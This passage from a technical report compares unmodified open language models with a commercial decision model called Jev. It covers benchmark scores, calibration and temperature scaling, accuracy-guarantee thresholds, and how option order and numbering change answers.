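Geuter and colleagues tested larger models on OpenDecisions, a test set they built that is ten times the size of the public JevBench set. It has 2,352 questions: 1,178 choices, 586 yes/no questions and 588 ratings. The questions cover four levels of difficulty and 23 languages, although 78% are in English. The largest group, with 694 questions, is about routing requests to a suitable model or team, much like the help desk's problem. Others involve business cases, policy rules, counting, or pairs of questions that differ in one detail.

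The labels have three origins:

- Code wrote and labelled 599 questions, so their answers follow from a calculation.
- Claude models wrote 1,443 questions. Three open models then answered each one with reasoning and without seeing the intended answer. A question stayed in if all three agreed with the intended answer, or if two did and the three models' average probability for it was at least one half.
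- Another 310 are real user requests. The same three models labelled these, and only unanimous answers counted.

For about three quarters of the questions, the correct answer is defined as the one that several language models agree on after reasoning. This is a sensible way to label thousands of questions, but it excludes questions on which capable models disagree, which may include some of the hardest real decisions. One of the three judges is also a Qwen model, which could slightly favour the Qwen models being tested.

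The Capability score is the average of two parts, Intelligence and Calibration. Intelligence is accuracy with a correction for guessing:

$$I = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

An accuracy of 80% on four-option questions gives a score of 100 × (0.80 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 73. Geuter and colleagues calculate this score separately for each question type and difficulty level. They weight the three types equally and the difficulty levels by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, from easiest to hardest.

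Calibration is based on the expected calibration error:

$$C = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{ECE}}{0.5}\right)$$

An ECE of 0.05 gives 90 points, which combine with an Intelligence of 73 to give a Capability of about 82. For ratings, half of the calibration part comes from the ranked probability score, which penalises probability more the further it lies from the correct level.

A model that gives every option the same probability gets an Intelligence of about 0 and a Calibration score close to 100, so its Capability is a little under 50. Differences in Capability understate differences in accuracy, because half of the score is Calibration, which can be high even when a model does no better than chance.

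### Four unmodified models against Jev

Geuter and colleagues ran four instruction-tuned models with the letter readout and ran Jev through its public service. The last column averages accuracy over seven public decision benchmarks, with 9,212 questions in total.

| Model | Intelligence | Calibration | Capability | Public JevBench accuracy | Average on seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.1 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 80.1% | 76.8% |
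| Gemma 4 12B | 64.0 | 86.8 | 75.4 | 86.1% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5 | 90.5 | 79.0 | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.9 | 87.4 | 79.6 | 91.8% | 88.4% |
| Jev | 71.9 | 88.3 | 80.1 | 86.6% | 88.0% |

Without any training for this kind of decision, the two largest models come within about a point of Jev's Capability, which is inside the margin of error. Their scores depend on temperature scaling, so even this approach needs some labelled questions. Without the scaling, Gemma 4 31B's Capability is 72.9.

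The 4B model got 185 of the public JevBench items right, close to the earlier results of 186 for SemIf and 188 for the numbered readout. It trails Jev by 15 questions, or 6.5 percentage points, on these items, but its Intelligence on OpenDecisions is 26 points lower than Jev's. Part of the difference between these gaps comes from the correction for guessing and the extra weight on hard questions. Nearly every system also gets JevBench's easy and standard items right, so those items do little to separate the small model from Jev.

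A separate project, deck31b, reads letter probabilities from the same unmodified Gemma 4 31B. With fitted temperatures it scored 81.3, 1.7 points above Geuter and colleagues' readout and 1.2 above Jev. These differences are also small enough to be chance, but the result suggests that the near tie with Jev is not specific to one prompt.

The seven public datasets include question classification, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and example decisions that TypeSafe published. Each dataset counts equally in the average, although the largest has 7,800 questions and the smallest, CommitmentBank (CB), has only 56. Gemma 4 12B appears to tie with Jev only because of CB, where it got 52 questions right and Jev got 46. Without CB, Gemma 4 12B averages 87.0% and Jev averages 89.0%. The two larger models still match Jev, with Qwen3.6-27B at 89.1% and Gemma 4 31B at 88.9%. On the largest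 dataset, both larger models are ahead of Jev by about one point.

### Instruction tuning

Geuter and colleagues also ran the base versions of three models, which have no instruction tuning, to find out how much of the result depends on that tuning. The chat-style prompt that failed badly on the base version of Gemma 4 31B would not have been a fair test, so they used a plain prompt with the same text, no chat-format markers, and "Answer:" at the end.

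| Model | Base version, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0 | 78.9 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.3 | 61.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.5 | 61.5 | 63.6 |

The numbers are Capability scores. With the same plain prompt, instruction tuning raises the score by about 15 points for Gemma 4 31B and 16 for Gemma 4 12B. The base 12B model does no better than the honest guesser described above.

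Almost all of the larger model's gain from fine-tuning is in accuracy. Its Intelligence score rises from 42.1 to 67.8, while its Calibration score rises only from 85.9 to 90.0. The base version puts about as much probability on the option letters as the tuned version (66% against 70%), so its low score comes from choosing the wrong letter more often, not from failing to answer with a letter.

Instruction tuning added only about 4 points for Qwen3.5-4B, so the benefit varies a great deal between models. The experiment can't show which part of the tuning helps. It could be learning to follow the stated criterion or just practice with multiple-choice questions. Either way, the instruction-tuned version, used with its own chat format, is the recommended starting point. The chat format alone added 14 points for Gemma 4 12B.

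### How large a model has to be

Accuracy on the seven public datasets rises steeply with size among small models and then levels off. Geuter and colleagues ran five sizes of Qwen3.5, all unmodified:

| Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 48.9% |
| 2 billion | 57.6% |
| 4 billion | 76.8% |
| 9 billion | 82.2% |
| 27 billion | 86.5% |

Doubling the size from 2 to 4 billion parameters added 19 points, while tripling it from 9 to 27 billion added about 4. The newer Qwen3.6-27B scored 88.3%, nearly two points more than its predecessor of the same size.

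A newer model can do about as well as a much larger, older one. The jqv project uses an unmodified Qwen3-32B, which is older than Qwen3.5-4B and has eight times as many parameters. In the official results that Li and Wagle list, jqv got 80.1% of the public JevBench items right, about the same as the readouts of the 4B model. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ.

The computation needed for a decision also depends on how many of a model's parameters are used for each token. Geuter and colleagues tested two Qwen mixture-of-experts models, which have 35 billion parameters each but use only 3 billion per token. They scored 86.9% and 86.7%, about the same as the ordinary Qwen3.5-27B, with far less computation per token.

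These tests suggest that a current 4B model can handle easy decisions but makes noticeably more mistakes than Jev, and that current models of about 30B parameters match Jev overall. The 12B model is in between. TypeSafe has not published Jev's size, so these tests can't show whether Jev performs better than other models of the same size.

### JEVal

In a third test, Duan and colleagues ran a newer Qwen model on their JEVal benchmark, which contains 11,257 questions from 36 existing datasets in ten areas, including law, medicine, finance, the use of software tools and personal preferences. Two human experts checked the task definitions and sample questions and kept only datasets whose reference answers people had verified. JEVal therefore relies less on language models' judgement than OpenDecisions does.

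About 85% of the questions are choices, with 2 to 255 options and a median of five. About 1,800 questions are in Chinese. Duan and colleagues took at most 200 questions from each of 58 subtasks to keep large datasets from dominating.

The letter readout of an untrained Qwen3.8-27B reportedly came "within a few points" of Jev's 78.4%, which agrees with the results for models of similar size on OpenDecisions. The gap could still be a real deficit, because with almost 11,000 questions even a two-point difference would be too large to attribute to chance.

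Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning scored 73.8% on the same benchmark, but that figure measures its written answers, not the readout. The model had to write its choice and a probability for every option in a fixed format, and invalid replies counted as wrong.

### Equal averages, different strengths

Gemma 4 31B and Jev have exactly the same Intelligence score on OpenDecisions, 71.9, but they don't get the same questions right. These are their accuracies on some of the groups of questions, again corrected for guessing:

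| Kind of question | Questions | Gemma 4 31B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 422 | 76.8 | 67.5 |
| Business use cases | 213 | 68.6 | 54.4 |
| Routing requests | 694 | 76.1 | 79.3 |
| Counting and arithmetic traps | 162 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| Pairs with one changed detail | 110 | 55.5 | 68.3 |
| Known answer probabilities | 35 | 57.8 | 94.1 |

The smaller groups are noisy, but gaps of ten points or more in both directions are probably not all noise. The tie depends on OpenDecisions' mix of questions, which Geuter and colleagues chose to resemble JevBench's. With more business cases and fewer counting questions, the unmodified model would have come out ahead.

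On the six benchmarks that Li and Wagle used, there is no tie at all. Geuter and colleagues drew their own samples and ran both Jev and the unmodified models on them:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.1% | 88.4% | 91.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| SciQ | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.3% | 93.5% | 96.5% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
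| MMLU | 69.8% | 75.3% | 84.8% | 85.9% | 91.8% |
| WinoGrande | 63.4% | 69.2% | 84.6% | 85.0% | 92.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41.3% | 54.8% | 62.8% | 70.3% | 84.0% |
| Average | 75.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 88.2% | 92.9% |

Gemma 4 31B equals Jev on BoolQ, where the passage contains the evidence, and on SciQ, where both are close to perfect. It is almost 14 points behind on MMLU-Pro, which tests specialist knowledge and reasoning. Geuter and colleagues attribute Jev's lead to general knowledge, since the benchmarks where it leads test knowledge more than the ability to read a given text. This explanation fits MMLU and MMLU-Pro, but it fits WinoGrande less well, because WinoGrande tests common sense more than facts.

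Jev has a similar weakness compared with stronger general models. Duan and colleagues found that in medicine, finance and law, the best decision model was three to six points less accurate than the best general model that writes its answers. But on questions about long documents, where the evidence is in the input, two decision models had the highest accuracy of all 25 configurations.

For the help desk, the message and the team descriptions contain nearly everything needed to choose a team, so an unmodified model of about 30 billion parameters is a reasonable substitute for Jev. OpenDecisions does not show whether the same is true for sorting medical queries by likely diagnosis, so a company that wants to do this would need to compare the systems on medical questions.

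## How well the raw probabilities are calibrated

The unmodified Qwen3.5-4B gives fairly reliable probabilities on JevBench. Li and Wagle measured an ECE of 0.057 without any correction, so its confidence differed from its accuracy by about six percentage points on average. For Qwen3-0.6B, the same readout had an ECE of 0.278. That model answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 85%.

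A larger model is not necessarily better calibrated. Gemma 4 31B is far more accurate than Qwen3.5-4B, but it often gives its preferred option a probability close to 1 whether or not the answer is right. Geuter and colleagues had to divide its scores by 6.0 for choices and by 7.2 for yes/no questions. The Qwen models needed much smaller corrections:

| Unmodified model | Temperature for choices | Capability before scaling | Capability after scaling |
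|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0 | 72.9 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3.8 | 65.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.4 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.4 | 59.0 | 63.6 |

For the Gemma models, the overconfidence seems to come from instruction tuning. Geuter and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions the same plain prompt and subtracted accuracy from average confidence:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
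|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.6 points | +14.7 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | +1.3 points | +23.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +10.2 points | +0.8 points |

Qwen3.5-4B shows the opposite pattern, so instruction tuning does not always make a model overconfident. Switching to a base model isn't a good remedy for overconfidence, because the base versions choose the wrong option more often.

Estienne and colleagues (2026) found raw token probabilities very poor, and used fine-tuning followed by calibration. Their finding fits the Gemma models better than it fits Qwen3.5-4B. A new model has to be tested before anyone can know whether its raw probabilities are usable.

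### What a temperature of 6 does

Suppose Gemma 4 31B chooses between two options and gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The difference between their logits is ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.60. A temperature of 6 reduces this to 0.77, and the probability of the preferred option becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.77}} \approx 0.68$$

The model still prefers the same option, but an answer that looked almost certain now has about a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Other probabilities change as follows:

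| Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 0.999 | 0.76 |
| 0.9999 | 0.82 |

An answer would need a raw probability of at least 0.9998 to pass the help desk's threshold of 0.80. Scaling lowers the preferred option's probability more when there are more options. If the preferred option has a raw probability of 0.99 and three others share the remaining 0.01 equally, scaling reduces the 0.99 to 0.46.

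The table also shows why a program should keep the original scores. Rounded to two decimals, 0.999 and 0.9999 both become 1.00, although they lead to different probabilities after scaling. Jev has this problem because it returns rounded probabilities. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) audited Jev and Laya, a small open decision model, and found that about three quarters of Jev's answers put exactly 1.00 on one option. No temperature can correct those answers, because the other options have a probability of zero, which scaling doesn't change. A team that runs its own model avoids this problem because it has the full scores.

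The correction lowers Gemma 4 31B's ECE from about 0.21 to 0.08 on hard choices, and from about 0.10 to 0.05 on yes/no questions. These figures are converted back from Geuter and colleagues' calibration scores.

Temperature scaling never changes which rating is most probable, but it does change the average rating, which many systems return as the score. Suppose a model rates a message's urgency from 1 to 5, with a probability of 0.96 on level 5 and 0.01 on each of the others. The average is 4.9. At a temperature of 7.2, the probability of level 5 falls to 0.32 and the average falls to 3.3, so an urgent message looks moderately urgent.

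Geuter and colleagues' results show the same effect. On ratings, scaling improved Gemma's calibration score from 72.9 to 87.6 but lowered its chance-corrected accuracy from 64.5 to 54.1, because their scorer uses the average level. A program can avoid this loss by answering with the most probable level and using the scaled probabilities only to express confidence.

### The labelled questions that a temperature needs

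Geuter and colleagues fitted temperatures for the unmodified models on 3,884 questions with known answers, held out from their training data. Fitting three temperatures, one per question type, should take far fewer examples, though they did not test how few.

The labelled questions used to fit the temperature must include some that the model gets wrong. Brom and Weigang prove that if the model gets every question right, there is no best temperature, because lowering it always improves the fit by pushing the probability of the correct answers closer to 1. A model that is right 95% of the time gets only about five of 100 labelled questions wrong, and the fitted temperature depends heavily on those five.

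The questions should also resemble the decisions that the system will make. A temperature that works on one set can make calibration worse on another:

- With a single temperature from a separate validation set, the ECE of the unmodified Qwen3.6-27B on six public datasets rose from 0.065 to 0.089.
- When Geuter and colleagues applied their procedure to Jev, its Capability fell from 80.1 to 78.8, so they left Jev's probabilities as they were.
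- For some of their fine-tuned Qwen models, the fitted temperatures were below 1, which would have increased confidence. Using them reduced the 4B model's Capability from 66.6 to 64.6.

After the last result, they raised every temperature below 1 to 1, so that their correction could only lower confidence. This makes sense if overconfidence is the greater danger, but it leaves an underconfident model uncorrected.

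Temperature scaling is a middle option between using a model's raw probabilities and fine-tuning the model. Like fine-tuning, it needs labelled examples, and it has to be repeated when the model or prompt changes. With the chat prompt, Qwen3.5-4B needed temperatures of 1.4 for choices and 1.3 for yes/no questions, but with the plain prompt it needed 0.85 and 0.66. Temperature scaling leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't damage the model's other abilities. Fitting takes almost no computation once the model has answered the questions, but the correction can't fix a wrong choice.

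### How much an ECE can show

The 0.057 for Qwen3.5-4B comes from 231 questions divided into 15 groups by confidence. That is about 15 questions per group, and chance alone makes confidence and accuracy differ in groups of this size. If a model is right with probability p on each of n questions, the average gap due to chance is roughly

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 17 questions at 70%, that is about nine percentage points, even if 70% is exactly the right probability.

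A perfectly calibrated model that answered half of the 231 questions with about 98% confidence and spread the others evenly over the groups between 50% and 93% would have an expected ECE of about 0.05. Qwen3.5-4B's 0.057 is therefore close to what perfect calibration would produce on such a small set, and the differences between the numbered readout, SemIf (0.061) and the fine-tuned reflex (0.070) are weak evidence of which is better calibrated. Qwen3-0.6B's 0.278 is much too large to be noise.

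Li and Wagle's larger benchmarks show the same contrast, with an average ECE of 0.058 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.272 for Qwen3-0.6B. Other tests of the 4B model gave quite different values. On images, its ECE was 0.014 for MMBench and 0.090 for MMStar. On OpenDecisions, its calibration score was only 81.2 even after temperature scaling, equivalent to an ECE of roughly 0.09. This may be partly because the score uses only the hard items among the choice questions.

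When Li and Wagle withheld the image from MMStar questions in control runs, accuracy fell to 28.8% and the ECE rose to 0.234. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was still about 52%, which was lower than with the image but far too high for its accuracy. A help desk could have the same problem with a message that says only "see the attached screenshot" if the program doesn't pass the attachment to the model.

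Other models' calibration also varies between test sets. Geuter and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.080 for Gemma 4 12B on public decision datasets and 0.167 on benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. Brom and Weigang cite one study that found Jev well calibrated on 37 datasets and another that found it systematically underconfident on a synthetic benchmark. A published ECE applies only to the data it was measured on, so a company needs to measure calibration on its own decisions.

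A low ECE doesn't mean that a model is accurate, either. Duan and colleagues' results on JEVal include two small decision models with a lower ECE than Jev but far more wrong answers:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 78.4% | 0.053 | 0.287 |
| Kev-0.8B | 49.6% | 0.043 | 0.617 |
| Intern-Decision-2B | 55.7% | 0.021 | 0.553 |

Kev-0.8B is wrong half the time, and its probabilities reflect this. A help desk could use them to pick out doubtful messages for a person to handle, but there would be many such messages. Jev has a much better Brier score than Kev-0.8B.

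Another useful measure is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Brom and Weigang measure this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative confidence score would get 50%, and a perfect one 100%. In their tests of Jev and Laya, the figure was between 80% and 96%. Unlike ECE, it doesn't change when a single temperature is applied to all answers to two-option questions, because the answers stay in the same order when ranked by confidence.

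### Legal mass in practice

After rescaling, you can no longer see the legal mass, which is the total probability the model gave to the listed options. Two options with probabilities of 0.18 and 0.12 become 0.60 and 0.40, the same as if the model had given them 0.60 and 0.40 originally. With a suitable prompt this rarely matters, since the four unmodified models in Geuter and colleagues' test on OpenDecisions had an average legal mass of over 99.4%. On one question in a hundred, Gemma 4 12B put more than 6.1% of its probability outside the options, and Qwen3.6-27B more than 4.9%, but even these amounts would seldom change a decision.

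The high legal mass depends on the chat prompt. With the plain prompt, it was 74% for the tuned Gemma 4 12B and only 30% for Qwen3.5-4B. Surprisingly, after temperature scaling, Qwen3.5-4B's calibration score was slightly better with the plain prompt (82.6) than with the chat prompt (81.2), although its accuracy was lower.

With the chat prompt, Gemma 4 31B put 99.99% of its probability on the option letters, the highest share of the four models, but it was also the most overconfident. This share, called the legal mass, indicates whether a model is answering in the expected format, not whether its probabilities for the options are right.

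### When a service changes the probabilities

A decision service may return probabilities that differ from the model's. Geuter and colleagues' serving code moves every yes/no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is closer, so 0.51 and 0.79 both become 0.801.

A reason for this is that JevBench counts yes/no answers between 0.2 and 0.8 as wrong. When Geuter and colleagues applied that rule to OpenDecisions, Jev's Capability fell from 80.1 to 73.8. Their fine-tuned 31B model stayed at 88.7 because it never returns a value in that range.

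The change makes the probabilities less useful outside the benchmark. If the original probabilities were well calibrated, answers at 0.51 were right about half the time and answers at 0.79 about four times in five, but the caller can no longer tell them apart. A help desk that acts on probabilities above 0.80 would now act on every uncertain "yes", because the rule sets each one to 0.801. Anyone who uses this code to decide which cases need a person should turn the rule off.

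Two services can also use the word "confidence" for different quantities. Brom and Weigang give the formula behind Jev's confidence, where K is the number of options and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability:

$$c = \frac{K p_{\max} - 1}{K - 1}$$

This confidence value is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. A confidence of 0.80 corresponds to a probability of 0.85 with four options and 0.90 with two. Laya's main confidence value is based on how widely the probability is spread over all the options, and with three or more options it can rank two answers differently than the highest probability does. A threshold chosen for one of these quantities doesn't work for another.

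### Probabilities that a model writes down

On JEVal, Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning had an ECE of 0.253, more than four times the 0.057 that Li and Wagle measured, but the two results come from different ways of getting a probability.

Duan and colleagues had the general language models write out their probabilities, while Jev and the other decision models returned probabilities computed directly from their scores. A "0.90" written by a general model is part of its generated text and need not match the probability it would give the option's label in a readout. The researchers' program didn't check that the written numbers added up to one, and it excluded invalid replies from the ECE.

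The 0.253 is evidence against asking Qwen3.5-4B to write out its probabilities, but it does not measure the calibration of the model's readout. The same applies to the 0.170 for Qwen3.8-27B and the 0.116 for GPT-6-Luna. The data from Duan and colleagues support their conclusion that decision models' confidence matches accuracy better than the probabilities that general models write out, but do not show that decision models are better calibrated than an unmodified model with a readout.

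The test questions differ too, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 0.253 and 0.057 to the method. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same questions with the same model.

### Confidence in an answer and the chance of an event

Two questions can have the same options and the same best answer but call for different probabilities. Suppose a bag contains six red balls and four blue ones. Asked which colour is more likely to be drawn, a good model should give red a probability close to 1, because the answer is certainly red. Asked which colour will be drawn, it should give red 0.60.

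Most benchmarks use questions with one correct option and test only whether the model's probabilities match how often its answers are correct. Some applications instead need the probability of an event, for example to estimate how many customers will accept an offer. A model that is well calibrated on benchmark questions may still estimate these probabilities poorly.

In *Language Model Probabilities Are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether token probabilities match the chances implied by the numbers in a text. For example, after a description of a fair coin toss, a model should give "heads" and "tails" equal probability. Even in simple cases, the best models they tested were poorly calibrated, and irrelevant details such as word choice and order affected the probabilities. GPT-4o-mini often favoured the first of two options, whatever their stated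 chances, while Llama-3.1-8B favoured the second. These models are old, so current ones may not have the same biases.

More recently, Duan and colleagues asked a model 200 questions about a hidden label that could be A, B, C or D. Half of the questions gave only the number of cases with each label. The other half also included whether a certain clue was present and how often that clue occurs with each label. Bayes' rule then gives the exact probabilities.

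For example, suppose the labels make up 36%, 26%, 20% and 18% of cases, and the clue occurs in 20%, 60%, 30% and 20% of the cases with each label. Before anyone looks for the clue, A is the most likely. If the clue is present, the probability of B is

$$\frac{0.26 \times 0.60}{0.36 \times 0.20 + 0.26 \times 0.60 + 0.20 \times 0.30 + 0.18 \times 0.20} \approx 0.48$$

and B becomes the most likely label, while A falls to 0.22. To do well, a model has to find the right label and also put the right probability on it. The error columns below give the average difference, in percentage points, between the reported and the true probability of the most likely label:

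| System | Right label, counts only | Error | Right label, with clue | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 100% | 53.8 | 67% | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, written answer | 48% | 18.7 | 38% | 21.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written answer | 98% | 2.9 | 46% | 12.4 |

Of the systems without reasoning, Jev was the best at finding the most likely label and the worst at estimating its probability. On the questions without a clue, it gave the most likely label an average probability of 89.4%, but the true average was 35.6%. The 89.4% is far too high as an estimate of how often the label occurs, though it would be a reasonable, even slightly cautious, measure of confidence that the label is the most likely one, since Jev identified that label correctly every time.

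The two Qwen models wrote down their probabilities in this experiment as well. It therefore doesn't show how well a readout of either model would do. (With reasoning, the 27B model's average errors fell below one point.)

Jev's high score on the 35 OpenDecisions questions with known answer probabilities is consistent with Duan and colleagues' result. The score measures corrected accuracy, not the error in the probabilities, so Jev can score well by finding the most likely option even if its probabilities are inaccurate.

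Geuter and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered Gemma 4 31B's Capability on these 35 items from 76.3 to 52.5, although it raised the score on the full set. A likely reason is that a temperature of 6 or 7, which corrects for overconfidence on ordinary questions, also turns a 90% chance that the model has correctly read from the text into about 59%. The size of the loss is uncertain with only 35 items, but the result is a good reason to fit and test probability questions separately.

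Errors of this kind add up when a program averages many decisions. Duan and colleagues used a fine-tuned 27B model to simulate about 330,000 voters in the 2024 US presidential election. The simulation picked the winner in 47 of 51 states, one more than an earlier simulation in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the votes, but its errors in the vote shares were about twice as large. Inaccurate probabilities can distort a state's vote share without changing the predicted winner, as long as the average stays on the correct side of 50%. All the simulations also favoured the Democratic candidate, so miscalibrated confidence was not the only problem.

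### From probabilities to a promised accuracy

If the probabilities are well calibrated, choosing a threshold is simple. Let a wrong automatic decision cost $C_e$ and a human review cost $C_r$. Brom and Weigang show that the cheapest rule is to act automatically when confidence is above

$$1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

The help desk's threshold of 0.80 is right if sending a message to the wrong team costs five times as much as having a dispatcher read it. If a mistake costs twenty times as much, the threshold should be 0.95.

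Many companies would rather promise a certain accuracy, for example that 95% of automatically sorted messages reach the right team. An obvious method is to try different thresholds on some labelled messages and use the lowest one at which at least 95% of the accepted answers are right. In Brom and Weigang's audit of Jev and Laya, this method failed to deliver the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations.

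An observed accuracy just above the target can easily be luck. Suppose 200 messages pass the threshold and 192 of them, or 96%, are right. If the true accuracy were only 95%, a result at least this good would still occur about a third of the time. Trying many thresholds and keeping the lowest one that meets the target makes a lucky result more likely.

Learn then Test requires stronger evidence before it accepts a threshold. It starts with the highest threshold that has enough accepted answers to test, and works downwards. At each step it calculates the probability of getting at least the observed number of right answers if the true accuracy were exactly the target. It continues while this probability is at most 5%, and keeps the last threshold that passed. For example, with 200 accepted messages and a target of 95%, at least 196 must be right. The guarantee held in all 190 evaluations, but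 more messages were sent to people.

High accuracy targets need many labelled examples. Even if the model makes no mistakes, the test needs 59 accepted answers to support a promise of 95% accuracy, and 299 for 99%. Labelled messages that score below the threshold don't count towards these numbers.

The guarantee also assumes that new messages resemble the labelled ones. Brom and Weigang chose a threshold for Jev on English requests and applied it to the same kind of request in 51 other language versions. The 95% guarantee held in only 8 of them. A guarantee based on clean text also failed when the text contained ordinary typing errors. On about 3,000 newly collected items in each of two sets, the guarantee held in four of six cases for methods with a statistical safety margin. Learn then Test was among the methods that failed.

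These results concern Jev and Laya, but the statistical argument applies equally to an unmodified model with a readout. The temperature and threshold both depend on the traffic used to set them. In Brom and Weigang's experiments with data that changed over time, rechecking the threshold every period met the guarantee most often when the model was getting worse. A help desk would therefore need people to label a sample of the automatically sorted messages as well as the doubtful ones, since otherwise nobody would notice a drop in accuracy.

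## How option order, names and numbering change the answer

The customer with the double charge needs the same team whether billing comes first or last in the list. A language model may still answer differently, because it can favour a position or a label regardless of the option's content, which researchers call selection bias. Huang, Teng and colleagues note in *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) that TypeSafe's own documentation for Jev warns of a preference for the first option and suggests testing whether an answer stays the same when the options are reordered.

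### Positions and labels

The effect was very large in some older models. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues put the right answer to every MMLU question under the same letter. LLaMA-30B got 68.2% right when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D.

Two kinds of preference could cause this. A model with position bias favours, say, the first option whatever its label. A model with label bias favours the letter A wherever it appears. In an ordinary list A always comes first, so Zheng and colleagues changed the labels to separate the two. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they measured how much accuracy varied with the place or label of the right answer:

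| Labels | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 points |
| The same letters, shuffled | 5.1 points |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 points |
| None (the model writes out the option) | 1.0 point |

Shuffling the letters put each one in every position, yet the imbalance between letters hardly changed, which points to label bias. Without labels, only position bias can remain. It was small in this model but still pronounced in others, including LLaMA-30B. Using numbers instead of letters as labels reduced the imbalance only somewhat.

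### How often a new order changes the answer

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* measures the effect of option order in current systems. Its main test has 1,700 questions from law exams and graduate-level subjects, with 4 to 32 options each. Two versions of Jev, twelve open imitations and six general language models answered every question in eight orders: the original, its reverse and six random ones. As a control, they also answered each question eight times in the original order.

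Both versions of Jev had an average accuracy of about 50% in every order, within two percentage points. But when the options were reversed, Jev 1.14 got 113 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 120 right that it had previously got wrong. It got 840 questions wrong in the first order and 1,079 wrong in at least one of the eight orders, which is 28.5% more.

The next table shows the share of initially right answers that turned wrong at least once in the seven later attempts:

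| System | Same order each time | Different orders |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, two versions | 8.8–9.2% | 27.0–27.8% |
| Twelve open imitations | 0–1.3% | 23.2–64.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42.1% | 48.0% |

The imitations give almost the same answers on every run unless the options are reordered. On 487 questions that Jev and all six general models first got right, GPT-6.1-sol kept 98.4% of its right answers through every order, while Jev kept about 85%. Four of the general models did better than Jev. GLM-5.3-Flash lost more right answers than Jev, but mostly because its answers vary even when the order stays the same. The general models could reason briefly before answering, so this doesn't show that written answers are more robust than answers read from probabilities.

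Short lists and easier questions help only partly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options, the two versions of Jev lost 16.4% and 22.1% of their right answers. On MMLU-Pro, where they were right about 86% of the time, they lost 8.7% and 10.2%. Each label moved with its option, but the experiment still cannot separate position bias from label bias, because a service can relabel the options before its model reads them.

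Huang and colleagues used the letter readout of an unmodified Qwen3-8B to identify the purpose of bank queries, adding wrong options to the list one by one. Shuffling the list changed 4.7% of the answers when it had two options and 17.0% when it had twenty.

Most of these changes happen when the model is unsure, but the readout's confidence doesn't show this. Huang and colleagues measured certainty separately by having the model judge each option alone. When that measure was at least 0.999, shuffling a list of twenty changed 7% of the answers. When it was below 0.8, shuffling changed more than a third. Yet the readout's average confidence was at least 0.93 in every certainty group, so the help desk's threshold of 0.80 would let many of these unstable answers through.

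Li and Wagle ran a similar test on images. The unmodified Qwen3.5-4B chose the same option under every rotation on 87.6% of MMBench questions. It was right every time on 82.4%, so it chose the same wrong option every time on about 5%.

After fine-tuning on text questions with shuffled options, the share of questions on which the models chose the same option in every rotation rose to between 90.2% and 91.3%. Nearly all the questions the models gained were ones the original model had already answered correctly in some rotations. The training therefore seems to have made the model less sensitive to order rather than better at reading images. Shuffling is a likely reason, but no model was fine-tuned with a fixed order for comparison.

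### Option 1 and option 10

Numbers have a possible weakness of their own. With a tokenizer that splits digits, options 1 and 10 share their first token.

Li and Wagle looked at 658 MMLU-Pro questions with ten options and counted how often their models chose option 10. They had fine-tuned the models with an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities, at several strengths:

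| | 4B model | 0.6B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45 | 18 |
| No anchor | 31 | 16 |
| Strength 0.01 | 32 | 9 |
| Strength 0.1 | 25 | 7 |
| Strength 1 | 24 | 2 |

At the strongest setting, the 4B model's choices of option 10 fell by 21, while its choices of option 1 rose from 123 to 147. It got a net 15 more of these questions wrong, compared with a net 10 more on the whole MMLU-Pro sample. The original model already leaned toward option 1, which would be right about 66 times if the right answers were spread evenly.

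Li and Wagle do not identify the cause. Their training loss compares only tokens that continue a valid number. In a list of four options, the closing bracket is the only such token after a 1, so the loss has nothing to adjust there, and short training lists are unlikely to have taught the model to close the bracket after a 1. The longer training lists don't seem to explain it either, because they have at least 27 options and most numbers that start with 1 continue with another digit. Oddly, a stronger anchor goes with a larger shift, although it should keep the model closer to the original.

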